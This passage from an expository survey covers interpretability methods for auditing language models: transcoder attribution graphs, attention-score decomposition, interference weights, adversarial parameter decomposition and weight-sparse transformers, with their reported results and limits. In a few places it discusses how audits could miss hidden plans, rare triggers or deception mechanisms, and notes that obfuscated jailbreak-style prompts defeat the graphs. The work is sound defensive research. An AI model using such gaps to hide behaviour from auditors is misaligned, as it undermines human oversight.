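These findings came from the substitute model, so the researchers edited the same features in the original. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model changed the words leading up to the rhyme to suit "habit". They also suppressed the features for both words and injected a "green" feature found in another poem. This affected the last word only when they made the edit at the line break, which is reassuring because an edit that was simply too strong would probably have had effects at other positions too. In a random sample of 25 poems, injecting "rabbit" or "green" made the line end with the injected word in 70% of cases. One line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit."

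There is strong evidence that Haiku sometimes selects a rhyme in advance, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, they could not tell whether the model had no plan or the transcoder had no feature for it. An auditor who looks for a hidden plan and finds none would also be unable to tell which was true.

Other groups have since re-implemented the method for open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. Hanna and Ameisen used it on Qwen-3 models of up to 14 billion parameters and found less planning. When they suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another, the larger models produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Without any edit, the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the new wording of the line did not lead up to the new rhyme, since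 under the same edit the models were equally likely to reach it from the original wording.

The 14-billion-parameter model did look ahead in a simpler task. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it output "an", and features for "accountant" were already active. Across similar prompts, setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely. On prompts the model had answered incorrectly, multiplying the planned word's features by five made the right article more likely, while boosting random features did not help.

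### What the features miss

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the share of each node's input that comes from something other than an error node, averaged with more weight on influential nodes. The feature in the example above, with 8 of its 10 units accounted for, would score 0.8. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that an auditor can trace back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. It is usually lower because losses accumulate. If 80% is traceable at each step, 64% remains after two steps and 41% after four.

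One example graph had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, so 39% of the influence on the output started in error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph for the same prompt scored 0.78 and 0.37. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) introduced a variant that divides the active features between layers more flexibly. This variant scored higher than three other designs on both measures over 100 prompts.

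Errors are most common on the prompts an auditor is likely to need help with. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Haiku refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source. Transcoders fit unusual text badly, and people trying to get around a model's safeguards often write it. Graphs also omit inactive features by default. If one feature causes a fault by switching off another that would have prevented it, the auditor has to guess which feature is missing or compare the prompt with a similar one on which that feature is active.

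Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They took their published examples from these successes, and even in those examples, the mechanisms they describe are a small part of what the model does.

A graph with no errors could still describe the wrong mechanism. When Ameisen and colleagues removed features from the original model, the effects on later features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions. When they made matching changes to the original model and the corrected replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore more reliable for single steps than for long chains of steps.

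Cross-layer features can also hide steps. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the graph from separate transcoders had a chain of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. The sparsity term encourages this because one feature that writes to many layers generally incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features that each write to one. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the original model does work in steps, an auditor will miss places where an edit could take effect.

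### Which features belong to the model

A feature can have a sensible label without corresponding to anything in the original network. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) looked for corresponding neurons in 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They found that many features read from and write to almost the same directions as a single MLP neuron. These "neuron features" were a minority of each dictionary but accounted for roughly half of the feature activity in late layers, and more in some models.

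The other features were less stable. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, and most of the features that appeared in both were neuron features. Of the million features in one layer's dictionary, about 22,000 reappeared, close to the layer's 20,480 neurons (counting positive and negative activations separately). They also compared how the transcoder and the original layer responded to small changes in their input. The transcoder scored about 0.3, where 1 means perfect alignment. The neuron features alone scored as well as the whole transcoder, and the other features alone scored about 0.05.

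Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons made worse replacements than transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski reproduced this result, then partly reversed it by adding a trained linear correction to the most active neurons. The corrected neurons matched the original model's output probabilities better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the MLP layers' outputs less accurately. So part of what a transcoder learns improves its reconstruction score but doesn't matter to the model's behaviour.

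Transcoders still separated some things that neurons did not. In a test on common two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase 75.6% of the time and the best neuron almost never did. Neurons also respond to a wider mix of inputs when weakly active. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the original model represents the extra features. They tested mainly single-layer transcoders, so the result may not fully carry over to Anthropic's cross-layer ones. It would still be sensible for an auditor to train the dictionary twice and be wary of any feature that appears in only one of the two runs.

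### Explaining attention

With attention patterns held fixed, a graph shows what information moved between tokens but not why an attention head moved it from a particular token. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt. An auditor would want to know whether the model recalled the date, followed a hint or favoured the middle option, but all three might give much the same graph.

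Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added the missing step. Before the final normalisation, a head's attention score depends on the activation vectors at two positions: the one that is looking and the one that it may look at. Writing both vectors as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features,

score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (fᵢᵀ W gⱼ) + bias and error terms,

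where aᵢ and fᵢ are the activation and direction of a feature at the looking position, bⱼ and gⱼ are the same for the other position, and W combines the head's relevant weights. The largest terms show which pairs of features drew the head's attention. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributes to each arrow in the graph.

In the multiple-choice example, the important attention heads responded to "correct answer" features on option B. Steering these features on the different options changed the model's answer, which supports the explanation. Error nodes hid how the model computed "correct answer", so the explanation went back only one step.

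The method also revealed a mechanism the researchers had not expected. Haiku seemed to answer whether a banana is yellow without recalling the banana's colour and then comparing it with the stated one. Some attention heads responded when the stated colour suited the object, and others when it clashed. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

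These explanations also have limitations. To assign each arrow to individual heads, Kamath and colleagues used autoencoders on the residual stream and gave up the linear arrows through MLP layers that transcoders provide. They explain each attention score separately, although how much a head attends to one position also depends on its scores for the others. Redundancy among heads is another problem. To stop Haiku from repeating a name after "Aunt", they had to edit 3–10% of its heads, but fewer than half as many when they prevented the other heads from compensating. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reduces the number of parts to examine by training the model further so that each head attends to fewer tokens. In GPT-2, this cut the number of heads needed to account for 90% of the attribution by a factor of 3.4.

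A head's role in one graph may be only a small part of what it does. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) studied a Haiku head that earlier work had linked to measuring the width of a line of text. The head also connected the two halves of years such as 1776 and linked the pieces of long words. An auditor who removed it to change how the model breaks lines would probably disturb those functions too.

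### Interference weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt, whereas a map of the connections between features could in principle cover all prompts. Each direct connection has a strength, called a virtual weight, which is the dot product of the direction one feature writes along and the direction a later feature reads along. Superposition makes these weights misleading. In the earlier example of three features in two dimensions, a feature that writes along (1, 0) has a virtual weight of −0.5 to any feature that reads along (−0.5, 0.87), only because three directions cannot all be at right angles in two dimensions. Connections of this kind that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour are called interference weights. Some of them are large and look functional on the map.

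Ameisen and colleagues tried to filter them out by favouring connections between features that are active together. The remaining connections made more sense, but this approach handles inhibition poorly, because a feature that reliably switches another off is never active alongside it.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the effects of the connections directly. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters, fitted a transcoder to its MLP layer, and wrote out all 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and logits. They then scored the weights in two ways. Effectiveness is the size of a weight's effect on the output probabilities. Helpfulness is the average change in loss, the model's prediction error, when they remove the weight. If a weight adds v to the logit of a wrong token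 that has probability p, removing it changes the loss by

ln(1 − p(1 − e⁻ᵛ)).

With v = 2 and p = 0.2, the loss falls by 0.19 nats (the unit of loss when logarithms are natural). With p = 0.0001, it falls by less than 0.0001. A large weight towards a token therefore barely changes the loss if other parts of the model have already made that token very unlikely.

Some of the model's large weights were misleading. The largest weight from the token "IN" to any output token favoured "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight could only do harm, but it was about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". A feature that responded to line breaks in computer code had its largest positive weights from token positions, but a second route through attention nearly cancelled them. The weights that mattered most were a weak positive one from the line-break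 token and strong negative ones from other whitespace tokens, which kept the feature from responding to those tokens. The large weights of a feature for Chinese text, however, were both sensible and helpful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.4, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful weights were mixed in the middle range. About 48% of a random sample were helpful on average, so even a one-layer model would leave an auditor with tens of millions of connections to read. Performance suffered badly when Turner and colleagues kept only 1% of the weights, roughly the number of parameters in the original model.

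Both scores are averages over ordinary text, so pruning could also discard a connection that matters only when a rare trigger appears. Measuring helpfulness for every weight took too much computation even in this tiny model. Turner and colleagues doubt that a better filter would help much, and suggest looking for different units in which fewer connections matter. They expect similar interference in methods that split up the weights themselves.

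## Splitting a model's weights into small parts

A transcoder imitates a layer with new weights of its own, so an auditor who reads one is studying a substitute. Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), a method from a team led by the interpretability company Goodfire, works on the original weights. It splits each weight matrix into small parts that an auditor could read, alter or delete in the model itself. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each matrix W as

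W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ

Each term u_c v_cᵀ is a rank-one matrix. Given an input vector x, it computes the number v_c · x and outputs that multiple of u_c, so the part reads from direction v_c and writes to direction u_c. With v = (1, 1) and u = (2, 0), for example, the input (3, 1) gives a reading of 4 and an output of (8, 0). Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of the parts, so adding it to the parts always gives the original matrix exactly. A matrix can have more parts than it has rows or columns, which allows separate parts for features in superposition.

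Countless sets of parts add up to the same weight matrix, and most of them would mean nothing to an auditor. VPD looks for a set in which the model needs only a few parts for any one input.

### Predicting which parts the model needs

A second network predicts a causal importance, g, for every part at every token position. A value of 1 means that removing the part would change the model's output, and 0 means it would not. The dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues give imply that this network has roughly 540 million weights, about eight times as many as the model they applied it to. Nobody has explained how it works, so its predictions need checking.

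To check them, VPD multiplies each part by a mask,

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be any number from 0 to 1. A part with g = 1 stays fully on. A part with g = 0 can have any strength from fully off to fully on, and a part with g = 0.4 can have any strength from 0.4 upwards. The leftover always counts as unneeded. If the predictions are right, the model's output should stay nearly the same for every choice of r.

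There are far too many choices to test them all, so training uses samples. It adjusts the parts and the second network together to reduce the sum of five terms:

1. The random-removal term sets each r at random and measures how far the output probabilities move from the original model's.
2. The adversarial term measures the same thing after an optimiser has searched for the values of r that do the most damage.
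3. The importance term adds up the causal importances, so that few parts count as needed at each position.
4. The frequency term adds an extra penalty for parts that the model needs often.
5. The leftover term penalises the size of Δ.

The frequency term discourages parts with several unrelated jobs. Suppose the model needs one part at 500 positions, 250 for each of two jobs. Splitting it into two parts, one for each job, leaves the importance term at 500 but reduces the frequency term from about 4,480 to about 3,990, because the frequency term multiplies each part's total by log₂(1 + total).

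### Why any combination must be removable

Bushnaq and colleagues use a counterexample to reject an easier test, which requires only that the output survive when all the unneeded parts are off together. For each text in the training data, someone could invent a separate set of weights that gives the model's output on that text, and mark it as needed only there. They could then add one more part, never needed, that makes all the parts sum to the original weights. This decomposition reproduces every output on the training data, but it is only a lookup table with one part per text. It could be built without looking inside the model, and it would fail on any new text.

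The lookup table fails once the masks can vary, because switching on the parts for other texts changes the output even though the decomposition marks those parts as unneeded. Varying the masks also makes VPD count both parts as needed in the earlier example, where two parts add +3 and −3 to a logit.

The rule should also let an auditor combine explanations. If one set of parts accounts for the output on one text and a second set accounts for the output on another, the two sets together should work on both texts. The rule also makes the method less likely to split one mechanism into many narrow parts. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available parts over an eightfold range, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, the number in use grew roughly in line with dictionary size.

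VPD has two predecessors. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which used components that each spanned the whole network and kept those with the highest attribution scores on each input. Every component took as much memory as the model itself. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) replaced the full-size components and attribution scores with rank-one parts, learned importances and random masks. Their method, SPD, needed fewer computing resources and was less sensitive to its settings, but they tested it only on toy models. In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to GPT-2 small, using only two sentences about athletes and their sports. Suppressing one part made the model less likely to link Tiger Woods to golf, but the model still named Woods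 as the most famous athlete in golf. VPD added the adversarial and frequency terms. When Bushnaq and colleagues left out the adversarial term, they could find masks that made a language model's output worse than random.

### Results on a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, which they trained on a public collection of text. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, and left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. VPD could use up to 38,912 parts and used about 10,000. It marked an average of 205 as needed at each token position, or 2.1% of those in use.

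They then measured the model's loss with different parts switched on. They also report pretraining compute recovered, which is the share of the original training run that the model had completed when it had the same loss.

| What stays on | Loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed parts, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
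| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each part at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Dropping the leftover raises the loss by only 0.01, but models improve so slowly late in training that this is equivalent to training with almost a fifth less compute. The 11.8% figure is probably the most relevant for an auditor, because it describes the model that remains if the needed parts are the whole explanation. Most of the remainder is in the parts marked as unneeded. Switching these on at random strengths lowers the loss from 2.94 to 2.84, so together they still contribute to the model's performance.

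Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the GPT-4 dictionary mentioned earlier recovered about 10% while replacing only one layer. This comparison favours VPD, but the models differ enormously in size, and the measure depends on how efficiently each was trained.

### Comparison with transcoders

In a more direct comparison, the researchers replaced all four MLP layers of the small model at once. VPD raised the loss less than single-layer or cross-layer transcoders did for the same number of active units, under all three ways of counting them. However, VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is closer to what the test measured than the layer outputs the transcoders were trained to reproduce.

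VPD lost this lead when the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too. One set of transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But the retrained transcoders worked well only under the conditions they were trained in. The researchers had trained some on the original model's activations and others on the slightly wrong activations that earlier replacements produce. When they tested each kind under the other's conditions, the increase in loss rose to between 1.6 and 3.5. VPD's increase stayed between about 0.32 and 0.42 under both conditions and when the researchers replaced only one layer at a time. So the transcoders had partly learned to compensate for particular errors, which makes their better scores less useful as evidence about the original model.

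VPD did worse on consistency. Across training runs with different random starting values, its best-matching read and write directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5. Ordinary single-layer transcoders scored 0.81 and cross-layer ones 0.61, though transcoders trained on the final output scored below 0.45. VPD's whole rank-one parts had a similarity of only 0.28. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, an auditor could still use a part to make an edit, but should be cautious about calling it the model's own mechanism.

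VPD has the clear advantage of treating attention matrices like any others, and its parts usually span several heads. In the second layer, one query part and one key part together made several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the query part greatly reduced that attention. An auditor who examined one head at a time would have seen only a piece of this mechanism.

### Six parts or 150

The small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 as the continuation of "The princess lost". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a minimal set of parts that would still produce "her" with all the others turned off, and found six. Two in the first MLP layer respond to "princess", and two in the last attention layer carry information about femaleness from that word to the next position. The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely.

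These six parts give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the whole model does. They also produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". The circuit does very well on the usual test of sufficiency, but four steps of adversarial search over the strengths of the other parts reduced the probability of "her" to below 0.0005.

The researchers then repeated the search but required the circuit to withstand adversarial masks. This search returned 150 parts, and the strongest routes among them consisted almost exactly of the original six. Under the same attack, the larger circuit still gave "her" a probability of 0.443. Some of the additional parts seem to suppress other continuations, and a test with everything else switched off would miss them.

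For "The prince lost", the stricter search found 160 parts, 95 of which were also in the princess circuit at the same positions. A simpler search again found six. When the researchers ran the princess sentence through those six, the model predicted "his". The parts carrying information from "prince" were also less specific to one gender than their counterparts for "princess", so the model may default to male pronouns unless something indicates otherwise. An auditor looking for gender bias could follow this up, but the evidence is from a single pair of sentences.

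Bushnaq and colleagues think, plausibly, that most published circuits would fail the adversarial test, because researchers rarely search for the worst combination of removals. However, the test sets parts to strengths that never occur in the unedited model, where every part is fully on. The six parts may well be the main route to "her", even though much else also affects the prediction.

### Editing a part by hand

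To test editing, the researchers chose a part in the third MLP layer that responds to the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They replaced the direction it writes with one that raises the logit for "o", so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The new matrix is

W′ = W − (u + αô)vᵀ

where ô is the direction for "o", scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign removes the old part. It also gives the new one the right effect, because v · x is negative on emoticons.

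The edit made "o" much more likely after these characters, but it also changed other predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues measured these side effects on the 20 tokens on either side of each emoticon and, separately, on all other text. They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a low-rank addition to a matrix. Near the emoticons, LoRA trained on 10 examples had a better trade-off between the intended change and side effects than the hand edit, but its trade-off was worse on other text. LoRA trained on 947 examples had a better trade-off than the hand edit on both.

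So ordinary fine-tuning works better if there are enough examples. The researchers call their example "cherry picked", since the model had several parts devoted to emoticons. However, they used the emoticon part to find LoRA's training examples, which an auditor without a decomposition would have to collect some other way. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* also acknowledges the performance gap and notes that this was the first editing approach the team tried.

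A later Goodfire post, *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, reports a more impressive edit to the same model, intended to destroy its ability to predict German while preserving its English. Training changed a single number, the strength of one part in the last attention layer. About four German tokens were enough to reduce German performance to chance while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens. The edit also left French and Spanish almost unchanged, although the training objective didn't include either language. LoRA often damaged both.

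The labels helped the author choose which part to edit. An earlier attempt had changed 16 parts and harmed other languages too. The author then read the labels, saw that most of these parts responded to foreign text in general, and kept the one whose label mentioned only German. That label was still not quite right, because the edit damaged Italian and a closer look suggested that the part was not purely German. The count of four tokens also excludes all the German text that the decomposition had already used. The best version of the edit reversed the part's sign, so that the part now works against German, and the result does not show that deleting the part would have been enough.

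### How far the decomposition is faithful

VPD's central claim is that masking any combination of the parts marked as unneeded doesn't change the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by giving the adversarial search more steps and measuring how far the masked model's output probabilities diverged from the original's.

| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
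| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

A model that guessed uniformly among all 50,277 tokens would have a loss of 10.8. The losses at 160 and 320 steps are higher because the model confidently predicts wrong tokens, even though the search could change only what the decomposition treats as at least partly unneeded. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, concludes that the decomposition only partially satisfies the any-combination requirement.

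Bushnaq and colleagues agree that the decomposition should be more robust, but argue that complete robustness is the wrong target. In a network with many circuits in superposition, each unused circuit adds a little noise. Suppose 1,000 unused circuits each add either +0.01 or −0.01 to a value, in roughly equal numbers. The total is usually a few tenths at most. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves about +5, which could easily change the output. That would be an odd reason to call all 1,000 circuits necessary, since no one editing the model is likely to remove exactly that combination. Bushnaq and colleagues propose checking whether the decomposition still holds under the removals that people would want to make.

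This standard is sensible for editing, but it does not fully account for the results. The researchers had already made the search use the same mask settings for all 128 sequences in a batch, to stop it from exploiting noise on individual inputs. With tens of thousands of settings to adjust, the search could still have fitted peculiarities of those sequences, but a collapse this large across a whole batch probably also reflects some systematic faults.

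Auditing may also require more of VPD than editing does. With VPD, someone investigating a suspicious output could read about 200 parts and ignore the other 9,800. But ignoring them is risky if the wrong combination of them can change the output completely. Rare behaviour is also a concern, because training averages every term over ordinary text. If a part matters only for an unusual trigger, VPD might leave it in the leftover or merge it with something else.

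### Larger models

In the post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* in May 2026, the team described parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". A commenter questioned whether the approach suits the mechanisms that matter most for safety, because VPD separates parts by when the model needs them, and a mechanism behind deception might be active on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers replied that VPD can find parts that are nearly always active, such as the pair that attends to recent tokens. The researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

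The first results on larger models are poor. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) ran VPD on one matrix each from GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They gave a language model four examples that activated one part and one example from a different part, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's parts scored 37% on GPT-2 but only 20% on Gemma and 22% on Qwen. Ignoring weak importances had improved VPD's scores in the original study, but here the scores for the two larger models stayed near chance.

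Cao and colleagues also removed parts to change chosen features in the matrix's output. Removing VPD's parts was no better targeted than removing randomly selected ones on any of the three models. The researchers' own method learns weight parts and features of the activations together, and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's own output. On Qwen, its edits were 6.7 times as well targeted as random edits when they aimed at one feature, and 11.1 times when they aimed at several.

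These results come from the developers of a rival method, who split one matrix at a time, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues split all 24 together. VPD also has several settings that need careful tuning for each new model. Even so, a slight disadvantage in the set-up is unlikely to explain scores at chance. Cao and colleagues suggest that VPD's training signal is too indirect in a deep model, because it has to pass back from the final output through all the later layers. Adding a term for the matrix's own output raised scores on the odd-one-out test a little, but only to about 25% on the two larger models.

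Cao and colleagues left VPD's removal terms out of their method after finding that the terms had mixed or harmful effects. They also dropped the requirement that the parts add up to the original weights. Their parts are easier to read and edit but are closer to a transcoder's features. The tests of readability and editing do not measure whether unneeded parts can be removed in any combination.

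## Training a model with very few connections

Parameter decomposition searches for separate parts in weights that ordinary training has tangled together. Another approach is to train the model with so few connections that its computations are less tangled from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while holding most of their weights at zero. An auditor can then trace a computation through the model's own neurons and weights without first fitting features or parts to them.

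Gao's post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* contrasts sparse weights with sparse activations. Each feature in a transcoder is rarely active but may connect to a huge number of others, whereas weight sparsity limits the number of connections. A weight of zero cannot be an interference weight, so the misleading connections that cluttered Anthropic's map of features do not arise. Gao describes the training cost as terrible.

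### Holding most weights at zero

After every training step, the procedure keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the others to zero. For example, keeping half of the entries 0.9, −0.05, 0.02 and −0.6 would give 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.6. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough, so training also determines which connections remain. All the weights can be nonzero at first, and the share allowed to be nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end.

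The researchers also mildly restrict activations, so that about one in four is nonzero. They add a full table that adjusts the logits based only on the latest token. This table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't need to store which tokens often follow which.

With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few residual channels, the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections, so training tends to concentrate it in a few places. When Gao and colleagues widened the model but kept the number of nonzero weights the same, it predicted text better and its circuits became smaller.

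### Pruning the model to one task

Even a sparse model does many things at once, so the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks and looked for the circuit that performs each one. Every task is a choice between two possible next tokens. In one, the model must track whether a variable holds a set or a string and continue with `.add` for a set or `+=` for a string.

The circuits consist of nodes and edges. A node is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To decide which nodes to keep, the pruning algorithm gives each one a trainable number τ and replaces its activation a with

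a′ = H(τ)a + (1 − H(τ))μ

where H(τ) is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise, and μ is the node's average activation over the training text. Deleting a node is therefore mean ablation. The algorithm leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts the τ values to reduce

task loss + k × (number of nodes kept).

A higher k gives a smaller circuit. H jumps from 0 to 1, which leaves no useful slope for gradient descent, so the algorithm uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. Unlike an attribution graph, the circuit has the same nodes for every prompt and token position in the task.

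Gao and colleagues count the edges in the smallest circuit that reaches a target task loss, usually 0.15, which is equivalent to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They compared a sparse model with a dense one (an ordinary model with few or no zero weights) that predicted Python about equally well. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller.

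A small circuit can still be hard to understand, so the researchers also interpreted three circuits by hand. Each took one researcher about a day. They chose circuits that looked simple and removed some unnecessary nodes that the algorithm had left in.

### How the model closes a string

In the simplest of the three tasks, the code contains a string that opens with either `("` or `('`, and the model has to close it with the matching quotation mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in four steps:

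1. A neuron in the first MLP layer is positive on both opening tokens, so it detects quotation marks.
2. A second neuron in the same layer is positive on `("` and negative on `('`, so it records the type.
3. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key. A head decides where to attend by multiplying a query from the current position by a key from each earlier one. Here the query is a positive constant, so the head attends mostly to the opening quotation mark.
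4. The same head uses the second neuron's output as its value, which is the information it copies to the current position. A positive value favours `")` and a negative one favours `')`.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the query is 1 and the key is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. Suppose also that the value at the opening mark is +2 for a double quotation mark. The head gives the opening mark e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or 97%, of its attention, so it copies about +1.95. With a single quotation mark, it copies about −1.95.

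The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have 41 connections, and this circuit uses nine of them. An auditor who wanted to remove the circuit would have only 32 others to check for side effects. On ordinary code, the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this node as a good example and that others are less clear.

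A second circuit gives better evidence that these explanations apply to the full model. It determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head checks whether the average is above a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should make mistakes on long lists. Two open brackets among 20 tokens give an average of 0.1, but two among 100 tokens give 0.02, which is less than the 0.05 from one bracket among 20.

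The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists. It also closed a flat list twice when the researchers put unmatched open brackets in an earlier comment. The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability. Studying the circuit therefore revealed a fault that nobody had been testing for. The bracket circuit was much less tidy than the first one, though. Its six main channels have 283 edges, and the simplified explanation leaves out other nodes with another 1,217 edges.

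### Sufficient and necessary, on average

Pruning directly tests whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. To test whether the circuit is necessary, Gao and colleagues fixed its nodes at their average values and left the rest of the model intact, which severely damaged performance on the task. This is encouraging for an auditor who wants to remove a behaviour, because the damage would not have occurred if the rest of the model could fully replace the circuit.

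In early experiments, the circuits performed much worse when the researchers replaced the activations of supposedly irrelevant nodes with activations from other text, as causal scrubbing requires, instead of with their averages. The researchers defend mean ablation by arguing that unnatural activations should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. Many nodes also carry information in the size of their activation, so a label such as "inside a list" is incomplete.

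*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports weaker evidence that extracted circuits are necessary. The researchers trained a weight-sparse model of GPT-2's size on web text and extracted circuits for four tasks. On two of them, including the Mary-and-John task, removing the circuit barely reduced the right answer's lead or even increased it. But about a third of this model's weights were nonzero, far more than in OpenAI's models, and the researchers chose nodes by estimating their individual effects instead of training a mask. The results are therefore better evidence about moderate sparsity with simple pruning than about OpenAI's models.

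### The cost of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights do not fit into them. On Nvidia's H100 chip, these units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the chip's other units. Gao and colleagues suggest several improvements but argue that even specialised chips could not make this kind of sparse model as efficient as a dense one.

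The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and the November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit. For a fixed model width, adding nonzero weights improves performance but makes the circuits larger. The behaviours that matter most in an audit may also need much larger circuits. In a comment on the work's announcement, the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked how the method would scale to a model's high-level goals and principles, which presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

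Yan and colleagues get sparse connections with less new training by starting from an existing model. Their method approximates each weight matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few places and writes to a few others. After further training, a version of GPT-2 built from these factors had a loss of 3.44, against 3.45 for their own weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights. The further training used 20.6 million tokens of text, compared with 2.9 billion for the weight-sparse model, not counting the text originally used to train GPT-2. Like a transcoder, the factored model is a substitute that approximates the original.

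### Bridges to a dense model

Since weight-sparse training takes too much compute to use on the most capable models, its value to auditors depends largely on whether a sparse model can reveal something about a dense one. Gao and colleagues found that sparse and dense models have trouble predicting much the same tokens, with a correlation about as strong as between two dense models with different random starting values. But two models could make the same mistakes for different reasons.

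In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) looked directly for circuits shared by dense and weight-sparse models. They trained both kinds of model to predict steps in simple logical proofs, and measured overlap as the number of items in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. The top ten attention heads in the dense model and in a model with 75% of its weights at zero had an overlap of 0.67. But many heads had tied scores, and the software had broken the ties by taking heads in numerical order. Breaking ties at random reduced the overlap to 0.03. The overlap between groups of connections was 0.16, about what would be expected by chance.

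Low overlap does not rule out a shared mechanism, because two networks can run the same algorithm in different places. But it does mean an auditor cannot assume that a sparse model's circuit will be in the same place in a dense one.

Bridges are an attempt to supply the missing link. The researchers take an existing dense model and train a sparse model alongside it, with a pair of maps before every attention and MLP layer. One map, the encoder, converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other, the decoder, converts them back. Training combines the usual prediction loss with three more terms:

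- The maps should accurately predict each model's activations from the other's.
- If a run starts in the dense model and switches to the sparse one partway through, the output should match the dense model's.
- The same should be true of a run that starts in the sparse model and switches to the dense one.

Each mixed run switches only once, because the number of possible combinations of layers doubles with every layer.

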